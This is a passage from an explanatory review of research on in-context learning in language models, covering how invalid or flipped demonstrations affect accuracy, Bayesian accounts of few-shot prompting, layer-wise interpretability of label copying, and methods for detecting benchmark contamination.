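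Still, the model did not imitate the invalid steps. When it reached the right answer, its solution was almost always valid, so it must have learned the method in training. The researchers conclude that worked examples mainly bring out a skill the model already has. They also point out that the model would have failed if the goal had been to learn invalid reasoning from the prompt.

However, the invalid solutions did not all contain the same mistake, so, like random labels, they gave the model no consistent wrong method to learn. A test equivalent to flipping the labels would repeat the same mistake in every example.

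When the steps in its examples were about a different problem, text-davinci-002 scored lower on GSM8K than it did with no solutions, which shows that it did use its examples. In 15 of the 20 replies that the researchers read, its solution had nothing to do with the question and was often on a stock theme such as cats and dogs. It had apparently learned from the examples that a solution need not be about the question.

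Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, changed the numbers instead of the logic. When they replaced the numbers in the examples with Greek letters, PaLM-62B solved 25.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 27.4% with normal solutions and 10.1% with none, so the altered examples kept 90% of the gain. But replacing the dates in calendar problems with the word "DATE" kept only 43% of the gain on those problems, and in a sorting task, examples with larger numbers raised the score from 60.6% to 80.0%. Boshi Wang and colleagues note that most of the altered solutions were still correct for the altered questions, which makes this weaker evidence about invalid reasoning.

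Stronger models were even less affected by invalid reasoning. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused the invalid GSM8K examples and found that the scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely changed, at 79.2% and 89.5%. Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on worked solutions to similar tasks, was hardly affected by any of the changes in the 2022 experiment. If a model can already solve the problems, the quality of the examples makes little difference.

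### Mistakes in examples that a model wrote itself

Li, Wang and Li (2023), in *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, had GPT-3.5 write five solved problems similar to each test question and then use them as its examples. On GSM8K, it scored 77.0% with its own examples, 77.4% with human-written examples and 73.4% with no examples.

The researchers then checked the examples used for 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones. All five examples were correct for 13 of the right answers but only two of the wrong ones. The researchers attribute the wrong answers partly to the faulty examples.

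Difficulty could also explain this result. The model's examples closely resembled the test question, so if it couldn't solve that kind of problem, it would probably get both the examples and the question wrong. Another comparison partly controls for this, using 20 questions that the model got right with its own examples and wrong with human ones, and 20 where the reverse was true. The model could solve all 40 with one of the two sets, so the groups should be about equally hard. The model's five examples were all correct for five questions in the first group and two in the second. That gap is much smaller than 13 to two, and with 20 questions per group it could easily be chance.

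Many of the harmless mistakes were not mistakes in reasoning either. One test question asked when to start baking a cake to serve it at 5:00 pm. In a similar example about lasagna, the model correctly worked out a start time of 5:20 pm, but the program that extracted the answer recorded it as 20. The program garbled the other four examples in the same way, and the model still gave the right time for the cake. Of the 40 right answers the researchers examined, only two came from prompts in which more than two examples had both fundamentally flawed reasoning and a wrong answer.

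A wrong answer in an example can matter more when it contradicts the reasoning. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that such mismatches are harmful, and its method for generating examples discards arithmetic solutions whose reasoning does not contain the final answer. The invalid solutions in the chocolate experiment had no such mismatch, because the last step always led to the stated answer.

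### Strong models and the answer format

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether worked solutions still help newer models. They used instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) and Gemma 2 families, along with Ministral-8B. They gave the models the 1,319 problems of GSM8K and 5,000 harder competition problems from MATH, with eight examples in most few-shot prompts. In every prompt, they told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command.

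Examples raised scores on GSM8K by making replies easier for the scoring program to read, even if the reasoning was no better. The program took the last number in each reply as the answer, and a model given no examples often wrote something after its boxed answer. In one case, the model correctly put 6 in the box, but the program recorded 12.

Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the number in the box. They first corrected only the zero-shot scores, which rose above the few-shot scores. They then applied the correction to every prompt and compared several ways of choosing examples. Few-shot scores were usually about the same as zero-shot scores or lower. When they varied the number of examples for two Qwen2.5 models, the occasional gains were about 0.2 points, or roughly three problems on GSM8K. On MATH, nearly all the few-shot scores were lower than the zero-shot scores.

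Some weaker or older models, including Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, still improved significantly with examples after the correction. For these models, the worked solutions seem to have improved the reasoning itself. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max generally helped the newer models more than traditional solutions did, but they beat zero-shot prompting only in certain settings, such as Qwen2.5-72B on MATH with six examples from Qwen2.5-Max.

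To find out why strong models gained so little, the researchers replaced half or all of the words in the example solutions with "XXX", or shuffled the words. In most settings the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models hardly changed. The researchers concluded that strong models tend to ignore the examples and rely on the instruction and their own ability.

### Why no gain does not mean no influence

The study's own results show that the examples changed the form of the models' answers, so the models ignored at most the mathematics in the examples.

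The damaged examples are weak evidence even for that. Intact examples had barely raised these models' scores, so there was almost no gain for the damage to remove.

Total scores can also hide many changes that cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 were wrong both times. The examples corrected 92 wrong answers and made 91 right answers wrong, changing the result on 14% of the test. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5, where switching between its own examples and human ones changed the result on about 22% of GSM8K problems but moved the average by only 0.4 points.

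Cheng and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, so random sampling cannot explain the changes in their experiment. But almost any added text might have caused some of these changes, because one different word early in a solution can alter everything after it. Replacing the examples with irrelevant text of the same length and counting the changes would show how many depend on the examples' content.

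A model may also use a method from the examples that it would have used anyway. Only examples with an unusual method, such as rounding every intermediate result up to the next ten, would show whether the model was following them or its training. These models scored no better with examples than without, so their few-shot scores on GSM8K mostly reflect skills they learned in training.

### Reasoning models that do worse with examples

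Examples can considerably worsen the performance of reasoning models. In *From Harm to Help*, Haonan Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models and two Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on solutions by its reasoning model R1. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 solved ones and put them in the prompt with R1's full reasoning. The two DeepSeek-trained models had therefore learned from solutions in the same style.

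All five did worse with examples than without, and more examples lowered accuracy further. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points and three lowered it by up to 35. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three.

The researchers describe two kinds of failure. The model may treat a similar question as the same question and copy steps that do not apply, or it may miss a useful method that the two problems share.

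Their main case of missing a shared method is a problem about 16 chairs in a row, in which no occupied chair may have occupied chairs on both sides. The example in the prompt dealt with a different rule, that certain people may not sit next to each other. It went as follows:

1. The example's solution listed every pair of neighboring seats and turned the rule into a list of forbidden pairs.
2. The same method would have worked for the chairs. Listing the neighbors shows that the rule forbids three occupied chairs in a row but allows two.
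3. The model skipped the list and assumed that no two occupied chairs could be adjacent, which was closer to the rule in the example.

If eight of the 16 chairs are occupied, the correct rule allows 2,907 arrangements, but the model's mistaken rule allows only nine.

The main case of copying is less convincing. The target problem is about numbers made from the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18. Haonan Wang and colleagues treat this as a step wrongly copied from an example about splitting the same digits into two groups. But the conclusion is correct if the number uses each digit once. The digits add up to 36, so the two sums must differ by an even number, and divisibility by 11 requires that difference to be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require one sum to be 7, but four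 different digits add up to at least 10. The model's error was overlooking that the last digit must be even.

The length of the examples may explain some of the loss. R1's reasoning in the AIME examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, so three examples would take up more than 18,000 of the 32,000 tokens the researchers allowed for context. A model that needed to write a long solution could have run out of space. The researchers did not compare the examples with irrelevant text of the same length, which would have separated the effect of length from the two failures.

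Their remedy, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), hides the example's solution while the model solves the target problem. The model compares the two questions, notes which ideas from the example might apply, and then solves the target problem using only those notes. A longer version, I2S+, lets the model check and revise its reasoning several times. Both versions use extra computation, so the table also gives results for a model that solves each AIME problem 3 or 32 times without examples and gives its most common answer.

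| Model | One attempt, no examples | I2S | Vote of 3 | I2S+ | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

I2S beats a majority vote over three attempts by 1.3 to 2.7 points, which is less than one problem in 30, and by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on GPQA. It avoids the harm, but most of its gain over a single attempt could come from the extra computation rather than from the examples.

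### Correct examples that mislead

A model can also lose accuracy when the examples are short and their answers are all correct. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, edited film reviews from SST-2 so that their sentiment changed, and updated the labels to match. For example, "I can say" became "I can't say" in a sentence calling a film wonderful, and the label changed from positive to negative. As a control, they replaced the reviews with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east. The table shows accuracy on ordinary reviews when all 32 examples in the prompt were of the type named.

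| Model | No examples | Ordinary reviews | Edited reviews | Neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

A likely explanation is that some models link the label to individual words. The edited examples pair "wonderful" with "negative", so they act like flipped labels on a model that gives little weight to "can't". Llama-2-7B-chat reversed about 43% of its answers and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 34%, as calculated with the formula for flipped labels.

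Results on edited test reviews mostly fit this explanation. Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on them without examples, 46.1% with ordinary examples and 93.9% with edited ones, so the ordinary examples lowered its score even though they were also correct. Gemma-4-2B is an exception, because edited examples lowered its score on these reviews from 52.7% to 28.8%.

A loss like this is stronger evidence that a model relies on its prompt than an unchanged score is that it doesn't, because a model that ignored its examples could not lose accuracy from them. But the loss has to be larger than irrelevant text would cause. Edited reviews lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 33 points compared with ordinary ones, while neutral facts lowered it by only about 4, so most of the loss comes from what the reviews and labels convey.

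Changes to the examples that don't alter their answers do less damage. Qiu and colleagues also used ProverQA, a set of logic problems, with eight worked solutions per prompt. They added irrelevant facts to the example problems and shuffled the premises, but kept the solutions valid. On the hardest problems, this lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 74.5% to 67.6%, still well above its zero-shot score of 56.5%. With irrelevant numbers added to the examples for math word problems, Llama-2-7B's score on the complex set fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B and 70B versions did not get worse.

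The results with ordinary ProverQA examples also limit how far the finding of Cheng and colleagues extends beyond mathematics. Across 12 models and three levels of difficulty, accuracy was higher with worked solutions than with no examples in 33 of 36 cases. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 82.0% to 87.1% on the hardest problems. Format may account for some of these gains too, because the models had to reply in a structured data format, and when the scoring program couldn't read a reply, it used the first character that looked like an option letter. Examples also still help current models on tasks whose facts exist only in the prompt, which the next section covers.

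## Bayesian models and measurements inside the network

Some researchers have tried to explain how examples and stored knowledge combine by treating each example as evidence and working out how it should change the model's answers. Others measure what the network's layers contain while it processes the prompt.

### Counting examples against a prior

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews with flipped labels, and the model assigns probabilities to two possible rules: the usual one, where "positive" means praise, and the flipped one, where it means complaint. Before the first example, stored knowledge gives the usual rule prior odds of, say, 20 to 1.

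Each example shifts the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its label under the flipped rule divided by the probability under the usual rule. Suppose the model expects a lot of labeling errors, so that a label follows the true rule only 60% of the time. A flipped label then has a probability of 60% under the flipped rule and 40% under the usual one, a ratio of 1.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio once for every example, as long as the labels are independent of one another given the rule:

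odds of the flipped rule after N flipped examples = (1/20) × 1.5^N

The flipped rule becomes the more probable rule when 1.5^N exceeds 20. This requires N to be greater than ln 20 / ln 1.5, or about 7.4, so the smallest whole number of examples is eight.

| Flipped examples | Odds, usual rule to flipped rule | Probability of the flipped rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
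| 7 | 1.17 to 1 | 46% |
| 8 | 0.78 to 1 | 56% |
| 16 | 0.03 to 1 | 97% |

The number of examples needed depends heavily on the label error rate assumed in the model. If that rate were only 5%, the ratio would be 19 and two examples would be enough.

Random labels cancel out on average, as in the tally in an earlier section, so the odds stay near 20 to 1. With "foo" and "bar", the two possible pairings start at even odds, and four examples raise the odds for the right one to about 5 to 1. Meaningless labels should therefore take fewer examples to learn than flipped ones, as Kossen and colleagues found.

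Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues introduced this account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They assumed that each training document comes from one of many hidden Markov models, which are simple text generators that produce words while moving between hidden states. To predict such text well, a model has to infer which generator produced it. Xie and colleagues call this generator a concept and showed that few-shot learning can arise from the same inference, with the examples as evidence about the concept. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that later work replaced the hidden Markov models with simpler topic models, and that almost any hidden information that helps with the task can serve as the concept. On this account, few-shot learning is mostly task recognition, because the model chooses among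 concepts it already has.

The score also depends on how the model uses the odds. A model might average over the rules, and the flipped rule's share of its prediction would then rise only from 46% after seven examples to 56% after eight. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) suggests that a model might instead select the most probable rule. It would then answer by the usual rule after seven examples and by the flipped rule after eight.

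Different Bayesian models can also predict different rates of learning. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Dalal and Misra (2024) treat the prior as a set of imaginary examples, α with the new label and β with the old one. After n real examples, x of them with the new label, the expected probability of the new label is (α + x) / (α + β + n). If α is 1 and β is 9, the probability reaches 50% after eight flipped examples, close to the result above, but only 65% after 16, not 97%. A researcher who can adjust both the prior and the rate can fit a Bayesian curve to many results after the fact, so a good fit is convincing only if the curve also predicts new results.

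### Predicting when flipped labels win

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested such a prediction. They changed the strength of the prior and the number of examples separately, and checked whether the two effects add together as the theory requires.

To change the prior, they used steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activity. They computed the vector by subtracting the average activity on one kind of text from the average on a contrasting kind. Their formula is:

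log odds of the new behavior = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, m is the steering strength, and N is the number of examples. The constants a, b, γ and α are to be fitted. (This α is unrelated to Dalal and Misra's.) If α is 0, every example counts equally, as in the calculation above. If it is greater than 0, each further example adds less. With an illustrative α of 0.5, four examples count as two, and the number needed to overcome odds of 20 to 1 rises from eight to 55. With α at 0, steering that cut those odds to 5 to 1 would reduce the number needed from eight to four.

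In the flipped-label test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read sentences of financial news whose three labels, "positive", "neutral" and "negative", had swapped meanings. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to the results at most of the steering strengths and used it to predict the results at the rest. Across strengths and numbers of examples, the predicted and actual probabilities of the flipped label had a correlation of 0.96. The correlation averaged 0.98 on five tasks where the examples taught the model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a psychopath. The model needed many more examples to learn the flipped labels than to learn these personas, which suggests a stronger prior, weaker evidence from each example, or both.

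The fit supports the idea that prior and examples add up on a logarithmic scale. It is weaker evidence about how flipped labels would work in longer prompts, because Bigelow and colleagues held out steering strengths but fitted the formula to data from every prompt length, up to 128 examples. They also fitted averages over 100 prompts. If the model switched suddenly on each prompt, but at a different point, the average would still rise smoothly, so the fit can't show whether the model averages over rules or selects one.

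### What a description is worth in examples

A prompt can also describe the task in words. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures the value of such a description as the number of extra examples that would reduce the model's error by the same amount.

Their test for language models was to estimate a hidden average from a few numbers scattered around it with a standard deviation of 60. The description stated, for instance, that the average itself came from a normal distribution with a mean of 510 and a standard deviation of 10. Such a description is as precise as (60/10)², or 36, examples. The ideal Bayesian predictor weights each source by its precision:

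prediction = (c × m + n × average of the examples) / (c + n)

Here c is the description's precision, expressed as an equivalent number of examples, m is the mean it states, and n is the number of real examples. If c is 36, m is 510 and four real examples average 550, the best prediction is 514.

For the ideal predictor, this description was worth 34.6 examples. For the five language models that Nguyen and colleagues tested with reasoning off, it was worth less than a third of that. With reasoning on, four of six models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B) came very close to the ideal predictor's error. Of the other two, gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic mistakes, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did noticeably worse than the ideal predictor with only one example.

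To check that the models were using the stated precision, the researchers changed only the standard deviation in the descriptions, from 10 to 30. The ideal value fell to 13.7 examples, and the values for Opus, GPT-6 Sol and Gemma with reasoning fell to between 11 and 14.

Even a small chance that a description is wrong removes most of its value. When the prompt gave a 10% chance that the description was wrong, its ideal value fell from 34.6 examples to 5.0. Nearly all of the remaining value came from using the examples to check the description. GPT-6 Sol and Opus matched the ideal with reasoning on, but without reasoning the description was worth only about 1 example to them.

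These results are a reason not to take the Bayesian account too literally for ordinary few-shot tests, where the model usually answers without reasoning first. A model that reasons can write out the weighted average, so its success may show that it can recall and apply the formula, not that its network weighs evidence this way automatically. But averaging numbers is an unusual task, and a model that does it badly without reasoning might still weigh labels sensibly.

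Nguyen and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on a related task, and these came close to the ideal without writing anything out. The transformers kept the priors they had learned in training. Those trained with 10% wrong descriptions gave each description a weight of about 0.88 even when every test description was right, so they got only 60% of the possible benefit.

### Reading predictions layer by layer

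A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which adds to a running list of numbers for every token. After the last layer, a fixed final step converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies this step to the list after an intermediate layer. The result shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, applied the logit lens to 11 models and 14 classification datasets, with up to 40 examples per prompt. Some prompts had only correct labels, while others had consistently wrong ones, such as "business" for every sports story.

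In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and false labels. The two accuracies diverged at what the researchers call the critical layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Accuracy with correct labels usually kept rising after that point, while accuracy with false labels fell.

Halawi and colleagues then switched off parts of GPT-J after layer 16. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, while feed-forward blocks process each token separately. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

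| Parts switched off after layer 16 | False labels | Correct labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 65.5 | 28.1 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 38.0 | 65.8 | 27.9 |
| Attention heads | 47.6 | 64.5 | 16.9 |
| Both | 47.7 | 64.0 | 16.3 |

Switching off the late attention heads recovers 10 points when the labels are false and loses about one point when they are correct. The feed-forward blocks have little effect. Much of the harm from false labels must therefore come from late heads that attend to the examples.

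Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model has the right answer internally but copies the wrong one. The table supports this only in part. With everything after layer 16 switched off, false labels still lower accuracy by 16 points, more than half of the original gap, so much of the loss arises by that layer. Stopping early also helps much less in some models. In GPT-NeoX, it raised accuracy with false labels by only 0.9 points, less than the standard error. With correct labels, stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets, so the late layers can reduce accuracy even when there are no false labels to copy.

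A further check suggests that the answers in the middle layers come partly from stored knowledge. The researchers replaced the film-review labels "positive" and "negative" with A and B, and again assigned them wrongly. The middle layers did better than guessing when the labels were the ordinary words, but not when they were A and B. The model has a stored link between praise and the word "positive", but no such link for the letter A.

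### The heads that copy false labels

To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues used a toy task in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. If the examples label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", a copying head processing "beet" attends to the "sport" labels after those three words. They scored each head by how much more it attends to labels on items of the same class than to other labels. They call the heads with high scores false induction heads, after the induction heads that earlier research found continue repeated patterns.

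They chose the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and set their output to zero. This reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false labels by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets, and accuracy with correct labels fell only slightly. Removing five random heads had little effect. The chosen heads also directly favored the false label over the correct one, while random heads on average favored neither. Because the researchers picked the heads using only the toy task, the result on the other datasets is good evidence that these heads copy labels in general.

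But about 60% of the gap remained. When half the labels were wrong instead of all of them, removing the heads closed only 15% of the gap. False labels must therefore also affect the model's answers through other parts of the network.

The copying heads also show why it can be hard to attribute an answer to one source. When the model labels "beet" as "sport", the label comes from the prompt. But the head finds the relevant examples only because the network learned in training to group beet with tomato and garlic.

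### One wrong example among correct ones

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied prompts in which the examples contradict each other. In one task, the model has to work out what operation a question mark stands for:

```
8 ? 6 = 14
3 ? 5 = 8
7 ? 2 = 5
9 ? 4 = 13
6 ? 3 =
```

Three examples fit addition and the third fits subtraction, so the best answer is 9. In another task, invented words stand for colors and objects. Without examples, the models could only guess, so stored knowledge could not supply the rule.

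A single wrong example among four to eight lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case. When it changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the new answer followed the wrong example's operation 81% of the time. The rate expected by chance is 50%, because there are only three operations and a model that switched at random would choose between the two wrong ones.

These losses don't fit the simple Bayesian calculation. If every example counts equally, addition should stay ahead with three examples for it and one against, and far ahead with seven for it and one against. The size of the loss also depended on the wrong example's position in the prompt, which should make no difference under that calculation.

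Jiao and colleagues looked for the conflict inside the models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained here to detect from the network's internal numbers whether a given operation was in use. In the early and middle layers, the probes detected both the correct and the wrong operation. The logit lens showed clear predictions only in the late layers, where the wrong operation also gained probability. The researchers concluded that the models represent both operations first and choose between them later.

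The probe results support this less strongly than they appear to. Jiao and colleagues trained each probe to detect an operation even if only one of the four examples used it. Detecting subtraction in a prompt with one subtraction example was therefore correct, but it doesn't show that the model was treating subtraction as a possible rule for the whole prompt.

They also identified two kinds of attention head. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, attend heavily to certain positions and change their output sharply when the example there is wrong. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, give less support to the correct rule when one example contradicts it. Removing ten or fewer heads of one kind improved accuracy on the arithmetic task by up to 11% in relative terms, while removing random heads lowered accuracy. The gains varied widely. Llama-3.2-3B gained nothing from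 losing five vulnerability heads and 11% from losing eight. Qwen3-4B never gained more than 2%, although its accuracy was almost perfect when none of the examples were wrong.

### Facts that exist only in the prompt

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where every necessary fact is in the prompt. The task places 16 fruit names on a four-by-four grid that is not shown to the model. The prompt lists the fruits passed on a random walk from neighbor to neighbor, then gives six pairs in which the second fruit is two steps to the right of the first. To complete a seventh pair properly, the model must work out the grid from the walk.

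A zero-shot prompt contains only this puzzle, while a few-shot prompt also includes other complete puzzles before it, with their answers and with the fruits in different places. These examples contain no information about the map in the test puzzle, but they raised accuracy in all three Qwen3 base models tested (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and on all five map shapes.

The examples might help the model build a better map. To test this, the researchers trained a probe that turns the network's internal numbers for each fruit into a point, usually in two dimensions. The training moves neighboring fruits close together and pushes the others apart. If the probe can then tell which fruits are neighbors in new puzzles, the network contains information about the map.

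The probe worked about equally well with no examples and with 32, so the map was already present when the model was failing. But its location in the network changed, and a probe trained on few-shot prompts could not decode the map from zero-shot ones.

To test whether the models use the map, the researchers erased it by subtracting the part of the internal activity that the probe reads, training a new probe on what was left, and repeating this up to 20 times. As a control, they removed equal amounts of activity in random directions. They compared how much each kind of removal lowered the probability of the correct answer. The extra drop from erasing the map was larger with 16 examples than with none in all 15 combinations of model and map shape, and significantly larger in 12. This is good evidence that the examples made the models rely more on the map.

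The puzzle has a shortcut, so the result doesn't show that the map explains most of the improvement. The six pairs and the question include 13 of the 16 fruits, and the answer is always one of the other three. A model that learns this from the examples can score 33% by guessing among those three, without any map. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the test puzzle, which destroys the map, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. They acknowledge that ruling out the fruits already used accounts for a large part of the improvement.

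Closed models provide stronger evidence that elimination is not the whole explanation. With 32 examples, GPT-6.1 Terra scored above 80%, and shuffling the walk clearly lowered its score. But the researchers could not examine its internal workings. So the clearest evidence that a model solves the puzzle with a map and the evidence about what happens to the map inside the network come from different models.

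### What a probe or a removed head cannot prove

Internal measurements are most useful for explaining failures. A low score alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the information or has it and doesn't use it. In the fruit puzzle, the probe shows that the model has at least some information about the map. In the film reviews with false labels, the logit lens shows that it has at least some information about the correct answer.

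A successful probe shows only that a classifier can extract the information, which the network may never use. The logit lens is a stricter test because it uses the model's own final step and needs no training, but later layers can still overwrite the information it detects. If either method fails, the network may still store the information in a form that a simple classifier or the final step can't read.

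Removing a head shows that it affects the answer, but the evidence comes from a damaged network. Setting the head's output to zero can produce internal states that never occur in normal use, which may lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the head's function. Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing the output with its average value instead. Other heads may take over the missing function, so a small effect does not prove that the head was unimportant. The random controls in these experiments rule out general damage as the main explanation, but they do not show that a head has only one function.

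There is still little internal evidence about ordinary prompts with correct labels. GPT-J lost only about one point when attention to the examples was blocked after layer 16, so late copying contributes little to its normal score. But the earlier layers had already processed the examples and could have used them for task recognition, task learning or both. Telling these apart would require the same measurements on prompts with no examples and on prompts with out-of-domain examples. The methods also need access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers can't apply them to closed frontier models and have to rely on scores instead.

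## Changes in confidence as a test for memorised benchmark data

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may score well because it has memorised the questions, even if it knows little about the subject. Five solved questions in a few-shot prompt show most models what the benchmark's questions look like, but a contaminated model has little to learn from them because it has already memorised the benchmark.

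Some recent base models have memorised a lot of benchmark data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which four base models received few-shot prompts and kept writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote other test questions and answers that were not in the prompt. It reproduced 85% of the science benchmark OpenBookQA, 80% of GSM8K and 7% of MMLU in this way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced less than 1% of each.

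An exact copy is direct evidence of exposure, but a model may have stored a question without writing it out. A small gain from examples is also not enough to show contamination. The strong mathematics models in an earlier section gained almost nothing from worked solutions, but they may already have been able to solve the problems.

### Datasets from before and after training

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, made an earlier version of the argument using accuracy and dates. They pointed out that a model may have seen many solved examples of a task in training, even if it has never seen the test questions. They call this task contamination. When it happens, a "few-shot" score reflects far more examples than those in the prompt.

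Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, including five versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 combinations of model and dataset, the dataset came out before developers finished collecting the model's training data, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards. They checked whether each model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. Models did so significantly more often on the older datasets, both with and without examples. The accuracy of models fine-tuned on each dataset had no relation to the dataset's release year, so the newer datasets were not simply harder.

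In 51 of the 56 combinations with newer datasets, the model also produced no examples of the task when asked for some. Only one of these 51 results was significantly above the majority baseline. This is weaker evidence than it looks:

- Going by the dates, only seven of the 51 involve the three newest OpenAI models. The open models scored close to the baseline even on older datasets.
- Asking for examples may have excluded some clean results from strong models. Li and Flanigan accepted any suitable example as a sign of contamination, and a capable model might invent one from the name of the task.

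A comparison of two GPT-3 versions is more convincing. From davinci-001 to davinci-002, average scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones. A general improvement should have raised scores on both. But OpenAI could also have trained the newer version on tasks that resembled the older datasets, and accuracy doesn't show whether it trained on such tasks or on the datasets themselves.

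### How CoDeC works

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measured confidence instead of accuracy. Their method, Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), has four steps:

1. Give the model one item from the dataset by itself. Record the log-probability of each token in the item and take the average.
2. Put another randomly chosen item from the same dataset in front of it and take the average again, counting only the tokens of the original item.
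3. Subtract the first average from the second.
4. Repeat this for every item and count the share of items for which the difference is negative.

In symbols:

Δ(x) = average log-probability of x after another item − average log-probability of x alone

contamination score = share of items with Δ(x) < 0

The program only records how much probability the model gives to the existing text, which can be the question alone, so the model doesn't have to answer anything. Zawalski and colleagues skip the first ten tokens of each item, because the change from one text to another could distort the result there, and average each difference over five random choices of the preceding item.

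The table works through five invented items. Log-probabilities are negative, and values closer to zero mean higher confidence.

| Item | Alone | After another item | Difference | Confidence fell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pens in boxes | −2.10 | −1.85 | +0.25 | No |
| Books on shelves | −1.40 | −1.52 | −0.12 | Yes |
| Two trains | −2.65 | −2.30 | +0.35 | No |
| Paint for a wall | −1.95 | −1.90 | +0.05 | No |
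| Tickets for a match | −0.60 | −1.10 | −0.50 | Yes |

Confidence fell on two of the five items, so the contamination score is 40%. For the last item, the typical probability of a token dropped from 55% to 33%. This drop counts the same as the small one for the second item, because the score uses only the direction of each change. The average difference is almost zero. Five items are far too few for a real test. The researchers found that 100 gave stable scores, and they normally used 1,000.

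### Why confidence should fall

If a model has not trained on a dataset, an item from it in the prompt provides useful clues about the vocabulary, style and layout of other items. Zawalski and colleagues show this with Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose training data did not include GSM8K. When they put a GSM8K problem about tickets to a ball game before one about boys and girls in a class, the model became more confident about most of the second problem's tokens. But when they put one physics abstract from the model's training data before another on a related subject, the model became less confident about nearly every token of the second abstract.

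The researchers give two main reasons. A model that has already learned the style of a dataset gains little from seeing more of it, and the added text may disrupt its recall of a memorised sequence.

The first reason alone doesn't explain high scores. If the added item were merely useless, confidence would rise about as often as it fell, and the score would be near 50%, as it is for untrained models. A score near 100% requires the added item to lower confidence almost every time, so the method depends on the second reason, for which there is less direct evidence. After the researchers fine-tuned a small Pythia model on GSM8K, the model put almost no attention on the preceding problem. This better explains why the problem stopped helping than why it would lower confidence.

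A few-shot prompt set off recall in ERNIE, but this need not contradict the idea of disruption. ERNIE often recited test questions in their original order, starting from the one it had just answered. CoDeC puts a random item before the one being tested, usually not the one that preceded it in the training text.

### Validation on known training data

Zawalski and colleagues tested the method on 13 models with 410 million to 56 billion parameters, all from developers who had disclosed the training data. For each model, they compared datasets from its training data with material published later, such as new benchmarks, books and news.

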